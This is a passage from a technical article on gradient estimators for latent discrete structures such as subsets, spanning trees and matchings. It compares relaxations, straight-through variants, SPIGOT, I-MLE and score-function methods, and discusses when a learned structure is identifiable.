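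In practice the procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds, so the result lies slightly outside the hull. After one round in the example, the row for "not" adds up to 0.90 and the row for "friendly" to 1.10. Choosing the temperature involves the usual compromise, because the gradients vanish almost everywhere if it is too low and the soft matching blurs if it is too high. For an image cut into pieces, a blurred matching puts an average of several pieces in each position.

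Adding Gumbel noise to each entry of the grid and then running Sinkhorn's algorithm gives a sample from the *Gumbel-Sinkhorn* distribution. This takes *n*² noise draws for a grid of *n* rows, whereas adding noise to every possible matching would take *n*!. Running the Hungarian method on the noisy grid instead of Sinkhorn's algorithm gives the corresponding hard sample. Mena and colleagues used these methods to sort numbers, solve jigsaw puzzles and identify a worm's neurons.

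### The noise is part of the model

For a single choice, Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Noise on the parts of a structure does not, because the Gumbel-Max result holds only if each whole structure, such as a tree, gets an independent draw. Two trees that share an edge also share that edge's noise, so their totals are correlated.

To see the size of the effect in the triangle, suppose the weights 4, 2 and 1 now come from the encoder's scores before any noise is added. If tree probabilities were proportional to tree weights, they would be 8/14, 4/14 and 2/14. With Gumbel noise on the edges, Kruskal's algorithm is equivalent to drawing edges without replacement and skipping any that close a loop, so the first two edges drawn form the tree. The probability of drawing AB and BC, in either order, is (4/7)(2/3) + (2/7)(4/5) = 0.610, compared with 8/14 = 0.571 under proportional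 weighting.

| Tree | Proportional to tree weight | Gumbel noise on edges |
|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | 0.571 | 0.610 |
| AB and AC | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| BC and AC | 0.143 | 0.105 |

The differences are small here, and neither column is more correct than the other. They come from two models of a random tree, and choosing a noise distribution means choosing between them. The regulariser *f* affects the gradient and the amount of computation it takes, but the hard samples depend only on the scores and the noise, so using the mixture entropy for the soft tree does not turn the second column into the first.

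The solver determines how much the shape of the noise matters. Sorting and Kruskal's algorithm use only the order of the utilities, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the hard subset or spanning tree unchanged. Chu-Liu-Edmonds compares differences between utilities, so the same transformation can change the arborescence. For arborescences, Paulus and colleagues tried Gumbel, Gaussian and negative exponential noise (in which minus the utility is an exponential arrival time). Only negative exponential noise gives a simple description of the samples. The procedure draws a parent for each word with probability proportional to the rates of the arrows into that word. If a loop forms, it merges the loop and draws a new arrow into it. This works because exponential waiting times are memoryless, so subtracting the earliest time from the others leaves their distribution unchanged.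 But negative exponential noise was also the hardest to train with, and models that used it did much worse than those with Gumbel or Gaussian noise. Paulus and colleagues therefore warn against adopting Gumbel or Gaussian noise by default without further analysis.

Having one score per part also limits what the model can express. Xie and Ermon point out that a general distribution over *k*-subsets of *n* items has one fewer free parameter than there are subsets, while their sampler has *n* − 1. When choosing five words out of twenty, the general distribution has 15,503 free parameters and the sampler has 19. No setting of those 19 can express a rule such as "keep 'not' only together with the word after it". The correlated model adds neighbour bonuses to recover some of this expressiveness.

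Another drawback is that the probability of a particular structure is often impractical to compute. Finding the probability of one ten-word subset under Gumbel noise directly from its definition requires summing the probabilities of the 3.6 million orders in which the ten words could have been drawn. This is a problem for *variational autoencoders*, models that learn to reconstruct their input from a latent variable, because their training objective penalizes the distance between the latent distribution and a fixed reference distribution. Both Mena and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues instead measure the distance between the noisy utilities, which has a simple formula. For Gumbel noise it is θ + e<sup>−θ</sup> − 1 for each part with score θ, if the reference has all scores at zero. This distance is never smaller than the distance between the structures themselves, so the model trains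 on a somewhat looser bound. In a check on single choices, Mena and colleagues found that they lost very little by doing this.

The score-function estimator has the same problem, because it multiplies the loss by the gradient of the sampled structure's log-probability. To include it in their comparisons, Paulus and colleagues had to treat the vector of noisy utilities as the sampled variable, which they describe as atypical.

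## Other ways of training through discrete structure, and how they compare

With the stochastic softmax trick, the downstream model trains on fractions of words, arrows or matches. Most alternatives keep the structures discrete. Straight-through methods pick one discrete structure and replace its zero gradient with a substitute. Marginalisation adds up the loss over many structures, and score-function methods sample a few structures and use only their loss values.

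### One hard structure and a substitute gradient

The straight-through estimator runs the downstream model on the highest-scoring structure *ẑ*. Backpropagation then gives γ, the gradient of the loss with respect to *ẑ*. The chain rule would multiply γ by the derivative of the argmax, which is zero, so straight-through uses γ itself as the gradient for the scores. (A common variant multiplies γ by the derivative of a softmax.) The procedure takes one run of the solver and one forward and backward pass.

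In the triangle graph of the previous section, the edges AB, BC and AC had utilities of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so the best tree was (1, 1, 0). Suppose γ is (−0.5, 0.3, −0.4), so the loss would fall if the entries for AB and AC rose and the entry for BC fell. Straight-through raises the scores of AB and AC and lowers the score of BC, even though AB is already in the tree and its entry cannot go above 1.

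SPIGOT, which Hao Peng, Sam Thomson and Noah Smith published in 2018, takes this limit into account. It moves from *ẑ* against the gradient, here to (1.5, 0.7, 0.4), and then finds the nearest point in the convex hull of the trees, (1, 0.65, 0.35). Subtracting that point from *ẑ* gives the gradient for the scores, (0, 0.35, −0.35), which no longer includes the useless push on AB.

*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (Mihaylova, Niculae and Martins, 2020) shows that SPIGOT and the straight-through estimator both train the encoder on an invented label. If we knew the true tree, we could train the encoder by ordinary supervised learning. Since we don't, both methods start from the predicted tree, take one gradient step to reduce the downstream model's loss, and treat the result as the true tree. SPIGOT keeps this label inside the convex hull of valid trees, while straight-through lets it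 fall anywhere. The label can only be as good as the downstream model, which is still poor early in training.

SPIGOT's projection can be harder to compute than the best structure. *Implicit maximum likelihood estimation* (I-MLE), which Mathias Niepert, Pasquale Minervini and Luca Franceschi proposed in 2021, needs only a solver that finds the best structure. It adds noise to the scores, runs the solver and passes the resulting structure to the downstream model. For the backward pass, it subtracts λγ from the noisy scores, where λ is a step size, and runs the solver again. It uses the difference between the two structures as the gradient, up to a constant.

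Assuming the triangle's utilities already include the noise, setting λ to 2 changes them to 2.39, 0.09 and 0.80. The best tree becomes (1, 0, 1), so the gradient is (0, 1, −1), and the update lowers BC's utility and raises AC's. If λ is 0.5, the best tree stays the same and the gradient is zero. A small λ therefore makes many updates zero, while a large one applies a local slope over a long distance. The method resembles the two-nudge shortcut for soft structures, but with hard structures the nudges have to be large.

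### How wrong straight-through can be

In the single-bit problem from the first section, the loss was (*z* − 0.45)², and the right answer was always to pick 0, because moving from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 0.1. Straight-through doesn't account for this difference because it uses only the slope at the sampled value. At *z* = 0 the slope is −0.9, which suggests that moving to 1 would greatly reduce the loss. At *z* = 1 the slope is 1.1, which suggests that moving back to 0 would reduce it even more.

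If we sample *z* and use the sigmoid's derivative in the backward pass, these two errors balance when the model picks 1 with probability 0.45, and training settles there. With the deterministic version, θ keeps crossing back and forth over the threshold and never settles.

*ReinMax*, which Liyuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the difference from the average of the slopes at both ends. Here that is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exactly right. It still evaluates only one sample per update, but reweights the slopes so that they average correctly over many updates. The price is variance. Suppose the model already picks 1 only 10% of the time:

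| Estimator | Average slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.009 | – |
| Straight-through | −0.063 | 0.054 |
| ReinMax | 0.009 | 0.16 |

Straight-through is fairly consistent and has the wrong sign. ReinMax is right on average but three times as noisy.

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a similar ratio in a small autoencoder for handwritten digits, with standard deviations of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They traced the noise to a weighting term that depends on the sampled option. Using the most probable option in that term instead reduced the standard deviation to 2.9, but made the bias too large for training. Their two new estimators average over the Gumbel noise that could have produced the sample, either directly or as a correction. One of the two had the lowest training loss at five of six latent-space sizes. The gains over ReinMax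 were below 1 in every case, whereas ReinMax improved on straight-through by 11 or more at all six sizes.

He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, compare these methods by the degree of polynomial loss for which they are exact. Straight-through is exact for linear losses and ReinMax for quadratic ones. Their own method, Fini, multiplies the slope at the sampled value by a weight that makes the estimate exact for all polynomials up to a chosen degree. Of the weights that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the lowest variance. For a Poisson count *Z* with mean λ, the degree-2 weight for the gradient with respect to log λ is (*Z* + λ)/2.

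They also prove that no weight can work for every smooth loss. A smooth loss can be flat at every whole number but higher at 3 than elsewhere. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the estimated gradient is zero, even though making 3 more likely raises the expected loss. The same construction works at the corners of a hull of trees. Any method that uses only the slope at one hard structure must therefore fail for some downstream models, and the slope alone can't show whether a given model is one of them.

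None of this recent work tested subsets, trees or matchings. Wang and Bui used categorical variables, and He and Wu used Poisson, binomial and negative binomial counts. *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (Hooper and Shekhovtsov, 2026) derives minimum-variance members of a broad family of straight-through estimators, again for integers and single choices. He and Wu remark that the resulting estimator does not consistently beat ReinMax in practice, despite its lower variance in theory. It is an open question how much of this progress would carry over to a tree with hundreds of interacting arrows.

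### Summing over structures

Exact marginalisation has neither bias nor sampling noise, and it can be feasible even when there are many structures. Suppose a model aligns "the staff were never kind" with "the waiter was not friendly" by choosing a partner for each word of the new sentence independently, so that words may share a partner. There are 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 possible alignments. If the model also predicts each new word from its partner alone, the sum of 3,125 products that gives the sentence's probability factorises into a product of five sums with five terms each, so computing it takes only 25 evaluations.

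Dynamic programs do the same for trees and segmentations by storing partial sums. All these shortcuts require the downstream model's score to split into the same small parts as the encoder's. If the downstream model is a network that takes a whole tree as input and produces a single output, its score doesn't split this way, and the network would have to run once for every possible tree.

*Structured attention* avoids this by averaging the structures before passing them to the downstream model. It computes the marginals of the soft tree without adding noise, then runs the downstream model once. However, the loss at the average structure can differ from the average loss over structures. In the single-bit problem with both values equally likely, the average loss is 0.2525, while the loss at the average value, 0.5, is 0.0025.

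*SparseMAP* (Niculae et al., 2018) replaces the marginals with the point of the hull nearest to the score vector. For the triangle, this is the Euclidean solution from the previous section, (1, 0.847, 0.153). Ordinary marginals always mix all three trees, but this point mixes only (1, 1, 0), with weight 0.847, and (1, 0, 1), with weight 0.153. In general, the mixture needs at most one more tree than there are possible arrows, and a solver can find these trees by repeatedly searching for the best tree under adjusted scores.

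This makes another kind of sum practical. *Sparse marginalisation*, which Gonçalo Correia and colleagues proposed in 2020, runs the downstream model separately on each structure with a nonzero weight and averages the losses. In the triangle, that takes two runs. The downstream model receives only hard structures, and the gradient is exact for the sparse distribution. However, the tree with weight zero contributes nothing, so even if it is the best one, the encoder gets no training signal from it until other updates give it a nonzero weight. The number of runs also varies, and tends to be largest when the scores are still close together.

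### Making the score function work on structures

The score-function estimator requires no slope with respect to the structure, but it does require a log-probability. The log-probability of the structure itself is often too hard to compute. Paulus and colleagues instead used the log-probability of all the noisy utilities, which adds a lot of irrelevant variation.

*Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (Struminsky, Gadetsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a better intermediate quantity, the *trace*, which is the sequence of choices the solver made. In the triangle, the probability of the tree with AB and BC, 0.610, was a sum over the two orders in which Kruskal's algorithm can add those edges. With the trace, we compute only the probability of the order that was sampled, which is 0.381 if AB came first. For a ten-word subset, this replaces a sum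 over 3.6 million orders with one product of ten fractions.

The estimate remains unbiased because the loss depends only on the final structure. Struminsky and colleagues prove that its variance is at most that of the estimate using the noisy utilities and at least that of the estimate using the structure's own probability.

The method requires a solver that uses the noise only to find which of several options arrives first. Sorting, Kruskal's algorithm and Chu-Liu-Edmonds meet this requirement, but the Hungarian method does not. For matchings, the proposed substitute is a greedy algorithm that repeatedly takes the earliest entry in the grid and deletes its row and column. It always gives a valid matching, but not always the best one.

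A *control variate* reduces the remaining variance by subtracting something that correlates with the noisy estimate and correcting for its average. The simplest version draws *K* structures for the same input and compares each loss with their mean:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(g(z_i)-\bar g\big)\,\nabla\log p(t_i),$$

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the trace that led to *z*<sub>i</sub>. In the single-bit problem at θ = 0, two samples that agree give an estimate of zero, and two that differ give 0.05. The average is the correct 0.025 and the standard deviation is also 0.025. Averaging two plain score-function estimates would leave a standard deviation of 0.09.

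REBAR, the method of Tucker and colleagues, builds its control variate from the relaxed loss. RELAX, a later variant, trains a separate network, called a critic, to provide the control variate. RELAX can work with a single evaluation of the real loss, which helps when evaluations are slow or impossible to repeat.

| Method | Forward pass | Main requirement | Bias | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
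| Straight-through | One hard structure | Best-structure solver | Yes | None if deterministic |
| SPIGOT | One hard structure | Solver and projection onto the hull | Yes | None |
| I-MLE | One hard structure, from noisy scores | Solver, run twice | Yes | Some |
| Marginals, SparseMAP | One soft structure | Sum over structures, or projection | None for the soft loss | None |
| Exact marginalisation | All structures | A loss that splits into parts, or few structures | None | None |
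| Sparse marginalisation | A few hard structures | One downstream run for each | None for the sparse distribution | None |
| Score function | Sampled hard structures | Log-probability, usually several loss evaluations | None | High without control variates |

### Two tree builders

Two models that build phrase trees from the bottom up show how much the estimator affects the design of a network.

Jihun Choi, Kang Min Yoo and Sang-goo Lee published a model in 2018 that is usually known as ST-Gumbel. It starts with one vector per word. For "the waiter was not friendly", it computes a candidate phrase vector for each of the four adjacent pairs and scores each candidate by its dot product with a learned query vector. It then adds Gumbel noise to the scores and merges the highest-scoring pair, say "not friendly". The model repeats this with the four remaining items and continues until only one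 is left, so a sentence of *N* words takes *N* − 1 merges. At test time it leaves out the noise.

The forward pass uses only the winner, but the backward pass uses the derivative of the softmax. The model has already computed the losing candidates, so it can use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if its choice moved slightly towards each of them. Every merge therefore gets its own detailed but biased signal. The search is greedy, so an early merge is final even if it rules out a better tree. Different merge orders can also lead to the same tree. Five words allow 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 merge orders but only 14 trees, so a tree that can arise in several orders has an advantage before any training.

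In 2016, Dani Yogatama and colleagues introduced a shift-reduce model, known as RL-SPINN, that reads a sentence from left to right. *Shift* puts the next word on a stack, and *reduce* combines the top two items into one phrase. To build ((the waiter) (was (not friendly))), the model shifts twice and reduces once, then shifts three times and reduces three times. A sentence of *N* words takes 2*N* − 1 actions, here nine, and each tree corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions. The log-probability of a tree is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, which the score-function estimator requires.

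RL-SPINN computes only the phrases it builds, and it never has to replace a hard action with a soft one. But its reward is a single number for the whole sentence, the log-probability the classifier gave to the correct label. REINFORCE applies this number to all nine actions, whether or not they affected the result. The reward also shifts during training, because the network that combines phrases is learning at the same time. An action sequence can get a poor reward only because the combining network has not yet learned to handle that shape of tree.

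These models differ in search order and in how many phrases they compute, as well as in their gradient estimators, so a difference between the trees they learn is weak evidence about the estimators. A controlled comparison of the estimators has to use the same network for each.

### Comparisons on the same task

Mihaylova and colleagues began with a problem that has a known answer. Points belong to ten clusters, and each cluster has its own linear rule for the label. The encoder must choose a cluster for each point, and the downstream model applies a rule for that cluster. The table gives medians over four runs. Cluster recovery is measured by the V-measure, which ignores how the clusters are numbered and is 100 when the chosen clusters match the true ones.

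| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cluster recovery |
|---|---|---|
| True clusters supplied | 88.5 | 100 |
| Softmax relaxation, no noise | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| Score function with baseline | 84.7 | 96.8 |
| Straight-through | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 81.3 | 91.5 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 80.5 | 89.7 |
| SPIGOT | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| One linear rule for all points | 60.0 | 0 |
| Score function without baseline | 59.8 | 55.6 |

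The softmax relaxation was the most accurate learned model, partly because it mixed clusters. Choosing an estimator by accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one of the worse ones for recovering the structure. Adding a simple moving-average baseline took the score-function estimator from useless to excellent.

SPIGOT's failure did not recur when Mihaylova and colleagues trained models with latent dependency trees. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, SPIGOT had the highest test accuracy, 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for SparseMAP and 83.2% for straight-through. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, SparseMAP reached 85.4%, SPIGOT 83.5% and straight-through 81.0%. But baselines without a latent tree scored 84.0% and 85.1% on the two tasks, respectively. The sentiment ranking is uncertain, because each method had only three runs and SPIGOT's standard deviation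 was 1.1 points. The data also had no true trees to compare with the learned ones.

Struminsky and colleagues ran the most direct test of stochastic softmax tricks against score functions. They used the same networks for both and the same number of downstream evaluations per update, so a method that drew four structures per example used a quarter as many examples per update. They tuned every method with 20 or 25 random settings, then reran the best setting from different starting points.

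In one task, models chose 5, 10 or 15 words from a beer review and predicted one of four ratings. With two selector networks, this gave 24 comparisons. The trace-based score function with the mean-loss baseline had a lower error than the relaxation in 13, a higher error in 10 and the same error in one. It agreed better with human annotations in 17. Most of the differences were small. Using a selector with three layers instead of one had a much larger effect. For five words on aroma, it raised the relaxation's precision from 28% to 56%.

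The methods differed more clearly on the tree tasks. In one, the model used the motion of ten points to infer the spanning tree that connected them. In the other, a simplified version of ListOps, the model computed the value of nested expressions such as min(3, 2, median(3, 5, 4)), whose brackets determine the correct tree.

| Mean over runs ± standard deviation | Relaxation | Trace score function, mean-loss baseline | Trace score function, RELAX |
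|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points: log-likelihood bound | −1861 ± 1117 | −1583 ± 571 | −2079 ± 569 |
| Moving points: edge precision (%) | 87 ± 21 | 70 ± 31 | 43 ± 31 |
| ListOps: accuracy (%) | 78.4 ± 8.1 | 87.3 ± 3.0 | 79.6 ± 9.4 |
| ListOps: edge precision (%) | 57 ± 20 | 78 ± 7 | 55 ± 17 |
| ListOps: edge recall (%) | 30 ± 19 | 61 ± 14 | 54 ± 17 |

For the moving points, the score function reached a better average training objective (higher is better) than the relaxation but recovered fewer of the true edges. When the model saw twenty time steps instead of ten, both methods had an edge precision of 83%. On ListOps, the score function was better on average and much more consistent, although the relaxation had the most accurate run, at 93.8%. Part of the gap may come from the noise rather than the gradients, because the relaxation used Gumbel noise and the score function used exponential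 noise.

The ListOps results also show that score-function estimators did poorly in earlier comparisons largely because of the version used. When Struminsky and colleagues used the log-probability of the noisy utilities, as Paulus and colleagues had done, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 60.3%.

Gradient variance predicted the final result poorly. On the moving points, the score function reached a better objective than the relaxation, even though its gradients had about ten times the standard deviation at the start of training and 26 times at the end. The score function was also slower, taking 137 milliseconds per update for spanning trees, compared with the relaxation's 123, and 249 for arborescences, compared with 175. RELAX took 535 milliseconds per update for arborescences.

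### What decides the choice

The downstream model usually determines the choice of training method before bias or variance becomes relevant. If it cannot process a soft structure or provide a meaningful gradient, neither relaxations nor straight-through estimators can be used. Struminsky and colleagues give the example of a language model that generates text by inserting new symbols between existing ones, in an order set by a latent binary tree. The model cannot follow a mixture of two orders, so they trained the tree with RELAX. If the loss splits into parts, or only a few structures are possible, exact marginalisation is feasible and no gradient estimator is needed.

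When several methods would work, the next consideration is how much compute the downstream model needs. Struminsky and colleagues recommend drawing several structures and subtracting the mean loss if the evaluations can run in parallel, and RELAX if only one evaluation is possible, as in many reinforcement-learning problems. Straight-through and I-MLE are attractive when there is a fast solver for the best structure but no practical way to sum over all of them, as with matchings. Relaxations are easy to add to an existing network and have low variance, but they require tuning the temperature and checking the model with hard structures.

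*GradInf* (Arya, Huot and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single gradient estimator works well in all settings. Its software lets users assemble one for their problem, although the case studies come from queues, finance and biology and do not involve latent structures. In the latent-structure experiments, the starting point of training often mattered as much as the estimator. With the relaxation on ListOps, edge precision averaged 57% but reached 82% in the best run, so a comparison based on one run per method could easily have favored either method.

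## What theory says about recovering the true structure

Even with exact gradients, unlimited data and an optimiser that always found the lowest possible loss, training could learn the wrong structure, because the loss depends on the structure only through the predictions, and several structures can lead to the same predictions. The true structure is *identifiable* if no other structure reaches the same lowest loss. Theorists usually ignore harmless differences, such as swapping the names of two grammatical categories.

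Some edges in ListOps, the arithmetic task from the previous section, are not identifiable. One example is the expression max [ 3 min [ 8 2 ] ], which equals 3. The reference tree treats each operator and its opening bracket as one symbol and has arrows from each operator to its operands. Every symbol except the root needs a parent, including the two closing brackets. The encoder has to read these brackets to work out which numbers belong to which operator. But once the tree contains the arrows to the operands, the downstream model can compute the answer without the brackets. Each closing bracket can therefore have any of the five operators and numbers as its parent, which gives 25 trees with the same answer.

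Paulus and colleagues therefore did not score edges to or from closing brackets. If they had, a model that got every other edge in this expression right could have had a precision of only 67%, or four edges out of six.

Some ambiguity remains even without the brackets. In max [ 3 max [ 8 2 ] ], the 8 and the 2 could attach to the outer operator instead of the inner one, since the result is 8 either way. A model that flattened every nested maximum like this would make no mistakes on the task. Leakage is similar, because a selector that selects "the" for every complaint can reach as low a loss as one that selects the complaint itself.

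### Trees from sentences alone

Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, studied grammars learned from sentences, without a downstream task. They call a grammar model identifiable if, for all but a negligible set of parameter settings, only finitely many other settings produce the same observable statistics.

Data can fail to determine the true structure even when sentences have only two words. Consider a model that picks a root word and then a dependent, which it places to the left or right of the root with equal probability. Suppose one grammar always makes "bark" the root and "dogs" its dependent, and another always does the reverse. Both produce "dogs bark" half the time and "bark dogs" the other half, so no amount of data can show which word is the root. With a vocabulary of eight words, the model has 63 free parameters, but the data determine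 only 35 independent numbers.

Three-word sentences remove the problem for this model because they include chains, in which one word depends on a second and the second on a third. The model applies its dependency probabilities twice in a chain, so two grammars that give the same probabilities to all two-word sentences will usually give different probabilities to these chains.

It may seem odd that anyone can learn about trees from data in which every sentence could have a different, unseen tree. Hsu and colleagues' method, *unmixing*, shows how it can work. Three words have two possible phrase trees, ((1 2) 3) and (1 (2 3)). In one of their simpler models, the statistics for each pair of words are an average over these two trees, and the three pairs involve only three unknown quantities between them:

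$$\mu_{12}=\tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_2),\qquad \mu_{13}=\tfrac12(\Psi_2+\Psi_3),\qquad \mu_{23}=\tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_3).$$

So Ψ<sub>2</sub> is μ<sub>12</sub> + μ<sub>13</sub> − μ<sub>23</sub>, and standard matrix methods can recover the grammar's parameters from such quantities. The halves come from assuming that every tree shape is equally likely regardless of the words, which is clearly false of natural language.

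Hsu and colleagues tested larger models numerically. A model fails their test if, at a randomly chosen parameter setting, the parameters can move in some direction without changing any of the observable statistics. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG), which rewrites each category into smaller ones with a probability for each rule, failed for sentences of three, four and five words, even with the full distribution over sentences. A PCFG that chooses the two parts of each phrase independently passed for sentences of at least three or four words, depending on the statistics used. Dependency models passed for sentences of at least three words, using only statistics about pairs of words. The tests covered vocabularies of two to eight words and sentences of up to nine words.

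These results are about parameters, and even a correct grammar may give two trees for the same sentence similar probabilities. They also assume that the grammar family contains the process that produced the data, which nobody can take for granted with English.

### Alignments with many best solutions

IBM Model 1 is a classic translation model that learns which words translate which from pairs of sentences. Its loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Toutanova and Galley (2011) showed in *Why Initialization Matters for IBM Model 1* that the loss can still have infinitely many minima, so an optimiser that reaches a global minimum may not recover the true word alignment.

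Suppose the only training pair is "short sentence" and "phrase courte". For each French word, the model adds up the probabilities that it translates each English word. Matching "sentence" with "phrase" and "short" with "courte" gives a total of 1 for each French word, and so does the opposite matching. A second sentence pair with "short" but not "sentence" could show which matching is correct. If two words always occur together, however, the data can't determine which translation belongs to which word.

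This is common in real text. In 10,000 Bulgarian–English sentence pairs, 30% of the word types on one side always occurred with some other word. When Toutanova and Galley trained the model from different starting points, almost all of these words ended up with noticeably different translation probabilities, as did 24% of the remaining words. In a corpus of 1.6 million pairs, 15% of Bulgarian word types still always occurred with some other word. More data reduces the problem but seems unlikely to eliminate it.

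### Random graphs and the choice of loss

When a hidden structure varies at random, as a road network does when roads close, a model should learn the probability of each edge. In *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024) prove that minimising the error of a single best prediction does not guarantee that the model learns these probabilities.

Their counterexample has one edge. Suppose, for example, that the output is 10 when the edge is present and 0 when it is absent, and that the edge is present 75% of the time. The prediction with the lowest mean absolute error is the median, 10. A model that gives the edge a probability of 51% or 100% has the same median and therefore the same loss. Squared error is minimized by the mean, 7.5, so it fixes the probability at 75% if the downstream model is already correct. But if the downstream model is also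 learning, it can output 7.5 whenever the edge is present, and the encoder can then give the edge a probability of 100%.

The proposed remedy is to train the model to match the whole distribution of outputs. Manenti and colleagues prove that a perfect match implies the correct distribution over graphs, under three main conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the true distribution and the true downstream function.
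- The downstream model must equal the true function. Otherwise it could treat missing edges as present and present edges as missing, and a graph with every edge reversed in this way would fit perfectly.
- For some inputs, with more than zero probability, every possible graph must lead to a different output.

Manenti and colleagues call these conditions "rather mild". That is reasonable for graphs with a continuous output at every node, but not for a tree inside a classifier. If the task has two labels, the output can distinguish at most two trees per sentence, so the theorem guarantees nothing, though an encoder that shares parameters across sentences might still find the right trees. In their experiments, Manenti and colleagues also draw the graph independently of the input, whereas a parse depends on the sentence.

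The method was tested on synthetic graphs with twelve nodes, where the true probability of each edge was either 0 or 0.75. The average error in the learned probabilities over twenty starting points was below 0.04, even when the downstream model was trained at the same time, which the theorem does not cover. By contrast, when the probability of the true edges was varied by hand, the mean absolute error barely changed for probabilities of 0.725 and above.

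*Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems* (2026) proves an identifiability theorem for particles that influence one another through a fixed hidden graph. The theorem requires the edge weights to be normalised, because otherwise stronger edges could compensate for a weaker interaction. It also requires a *coercivity condition*, which ensures that the expected loss distinguishes between different normalised settings. Much of the difficulty is in checking whether a given system meets that condition.

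### A grammar that networks can learn

The most encouraging result is for an artificial language. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) defines a random grammar with *L* levels and *v* symbols at each level. Each symbol can turn into any of *m*<sub>2</sub> pairs or *m*<sub>3</sub> triples of symbols from the level below, and no pair or triple has more than one possible parent. The learner receives only the sentence and its label, which is the symbol at the top of the tree. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length.

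The label is enough to recover the rules of a context-free grammar because it is related to a parent symbol but not to which pair of symbols the parent produced. If *ab* and *cd* can both come from the same parent, they therefore correlate with the label in the same way. An algorithm can group pairs by these correlations, treat each group as a parent symbol, and repeat the process one level up. Because *ab* may also occur inside a triple *abc*, the algorithm subtracts the contribution of the pairs before it groups the triples.

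Parley and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the rules, up to the names of the symbols, if the correlations are exact and the vocabulary is large enough. They also derive how many sentences it takes to measure the correlations. For large vocabularies, the number grows as

$$P^*\sim\left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1},$$

where *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that a symbol turns into a pair. If pairs and triples are equally likely, each extra level multiplies the requirement by 8*m*<sub>2</sub>. This is polynomial in the typical sentence length, despite the exponential number of trees.

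For neural networks the same formula is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that gradient descent follows this procedure. The experiments support it well. The formula predicts that the amount of data needed grows as *v*<sup>2</sup> in one setting and as *v*<sup>5</sup> in another. When Parley and colleagues rescaled the learning curves of convolutional networks by these predictions, the curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided. Transformers also fitted the *v*<sup>2</sup> prediction. However, these curves show classification loss, not the accuracy of any trees. The conclusion that the networks parse relies on an argument that a network without the tree would need far more data. Earlier work had shown this in detail only for trees of a fixed shape.

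This does not contradict the negative result for general PCFGs, because this learner has labels and each pair has only one parent. The setting is still far from natural language. Every word sits at the same depth, so the grammar has no recursion, such as a clause inside another clause. The random rules also ensure that the label correlates with symbols at every level. In the fixed-shape version, learning becomes virtually impossible if the rules are tuned to remove these correlations. A sentiment label probably carries little information about many of the distinctions that linguists draw in a parse.

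### Three causes of a wrong structure

A network can learn the wrong structure because the objective does not determine the right one, because the optimiser misses it, or because a biased gradient estimator leads away from it. (Too little data is a further possibility, but that problem should shrink as the dataset grows.)

The objective can even score a wrong structure higher than the true one. *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (Liang and Klein, 2008) describes a dependency model trained only on sequences of an article, an adjective and a noun, such as "the old waiter". Linguists attach both "the" and "old" to "waiter". The model can fit the data perfectly with a chain in which each word has at most one dependent, but not with the linguists' tree. More data would only increase the chain's advantage.

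The optimiser can fail even with exact gradients. For a fixed predictor, a selector's expected loss is a weighted average of the losses for each rationale, so it is linear in the selector's probabilities. If the predictor adapts fully to each selector, the loss becomes the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) uses this to show how training gets trapped. In its example, the selector chooses one of two sentences, and always choosing the worse one is a local minimum. To escape, the selector would have to mix the two choices, which at first raises the loss.

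Summing over all trees doesn't avoid the problem, because the resulting objective is a non-convex mixture with one component per tree. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) suggests this is why the share of grammatically valid parses ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 across runs that differed only in random seed. But the model also uses straight-through gradients, so bias in the gradient estimates may have contributed.

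In the single-bit problem from the first section, bias alone causes relaxed training at temperature 1 to move away from the right answer, even when it starts very close to it.

If the true structure is known, starting training from it can distinguish the three causes. The downstream model should first learn to use the true structure, and the loss to monitor is the one computed with hard structures.

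| Cause | Hard loss of the true structure, compared with the learned one | What happens when training starts from the true structure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective does not determine it | Equal or higher | The structure may change, and the hard loss stays level or falls |
| Optimiser misses it | Lower | The structure stays, even with the original estimator |
| Estimator is biased | Lower | The structure stays with exact gradients but changes with the biased ones, and the hard loss rises |

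Liang and Klein ran a version of this test on a PCFG. They estimated its parameters from annotated trees, then continued training on the sentences alone with an algorithm that sums over all trees exactly. The fit to the sentences improved, but the trees became less accurate. Neither the optimiser nor a biased estimator can explain the loss of accuracy, so the cause was the objective.

The evidence from ListOps suggests instead that the true tree does have the lower loss and that the optimiser or the estimator failed to find it. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments, a network given the reference trees reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the best models that had to learn them, although the margin of error on the second figure is two to three points. Exact gradients on short expressions could show whether the optimiser or the estimator was responsible. With five symbols and a fixed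 root, there are only 125 possible trees, few enough to run the downstream model on every one.

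## Experiments in which the true structure is known

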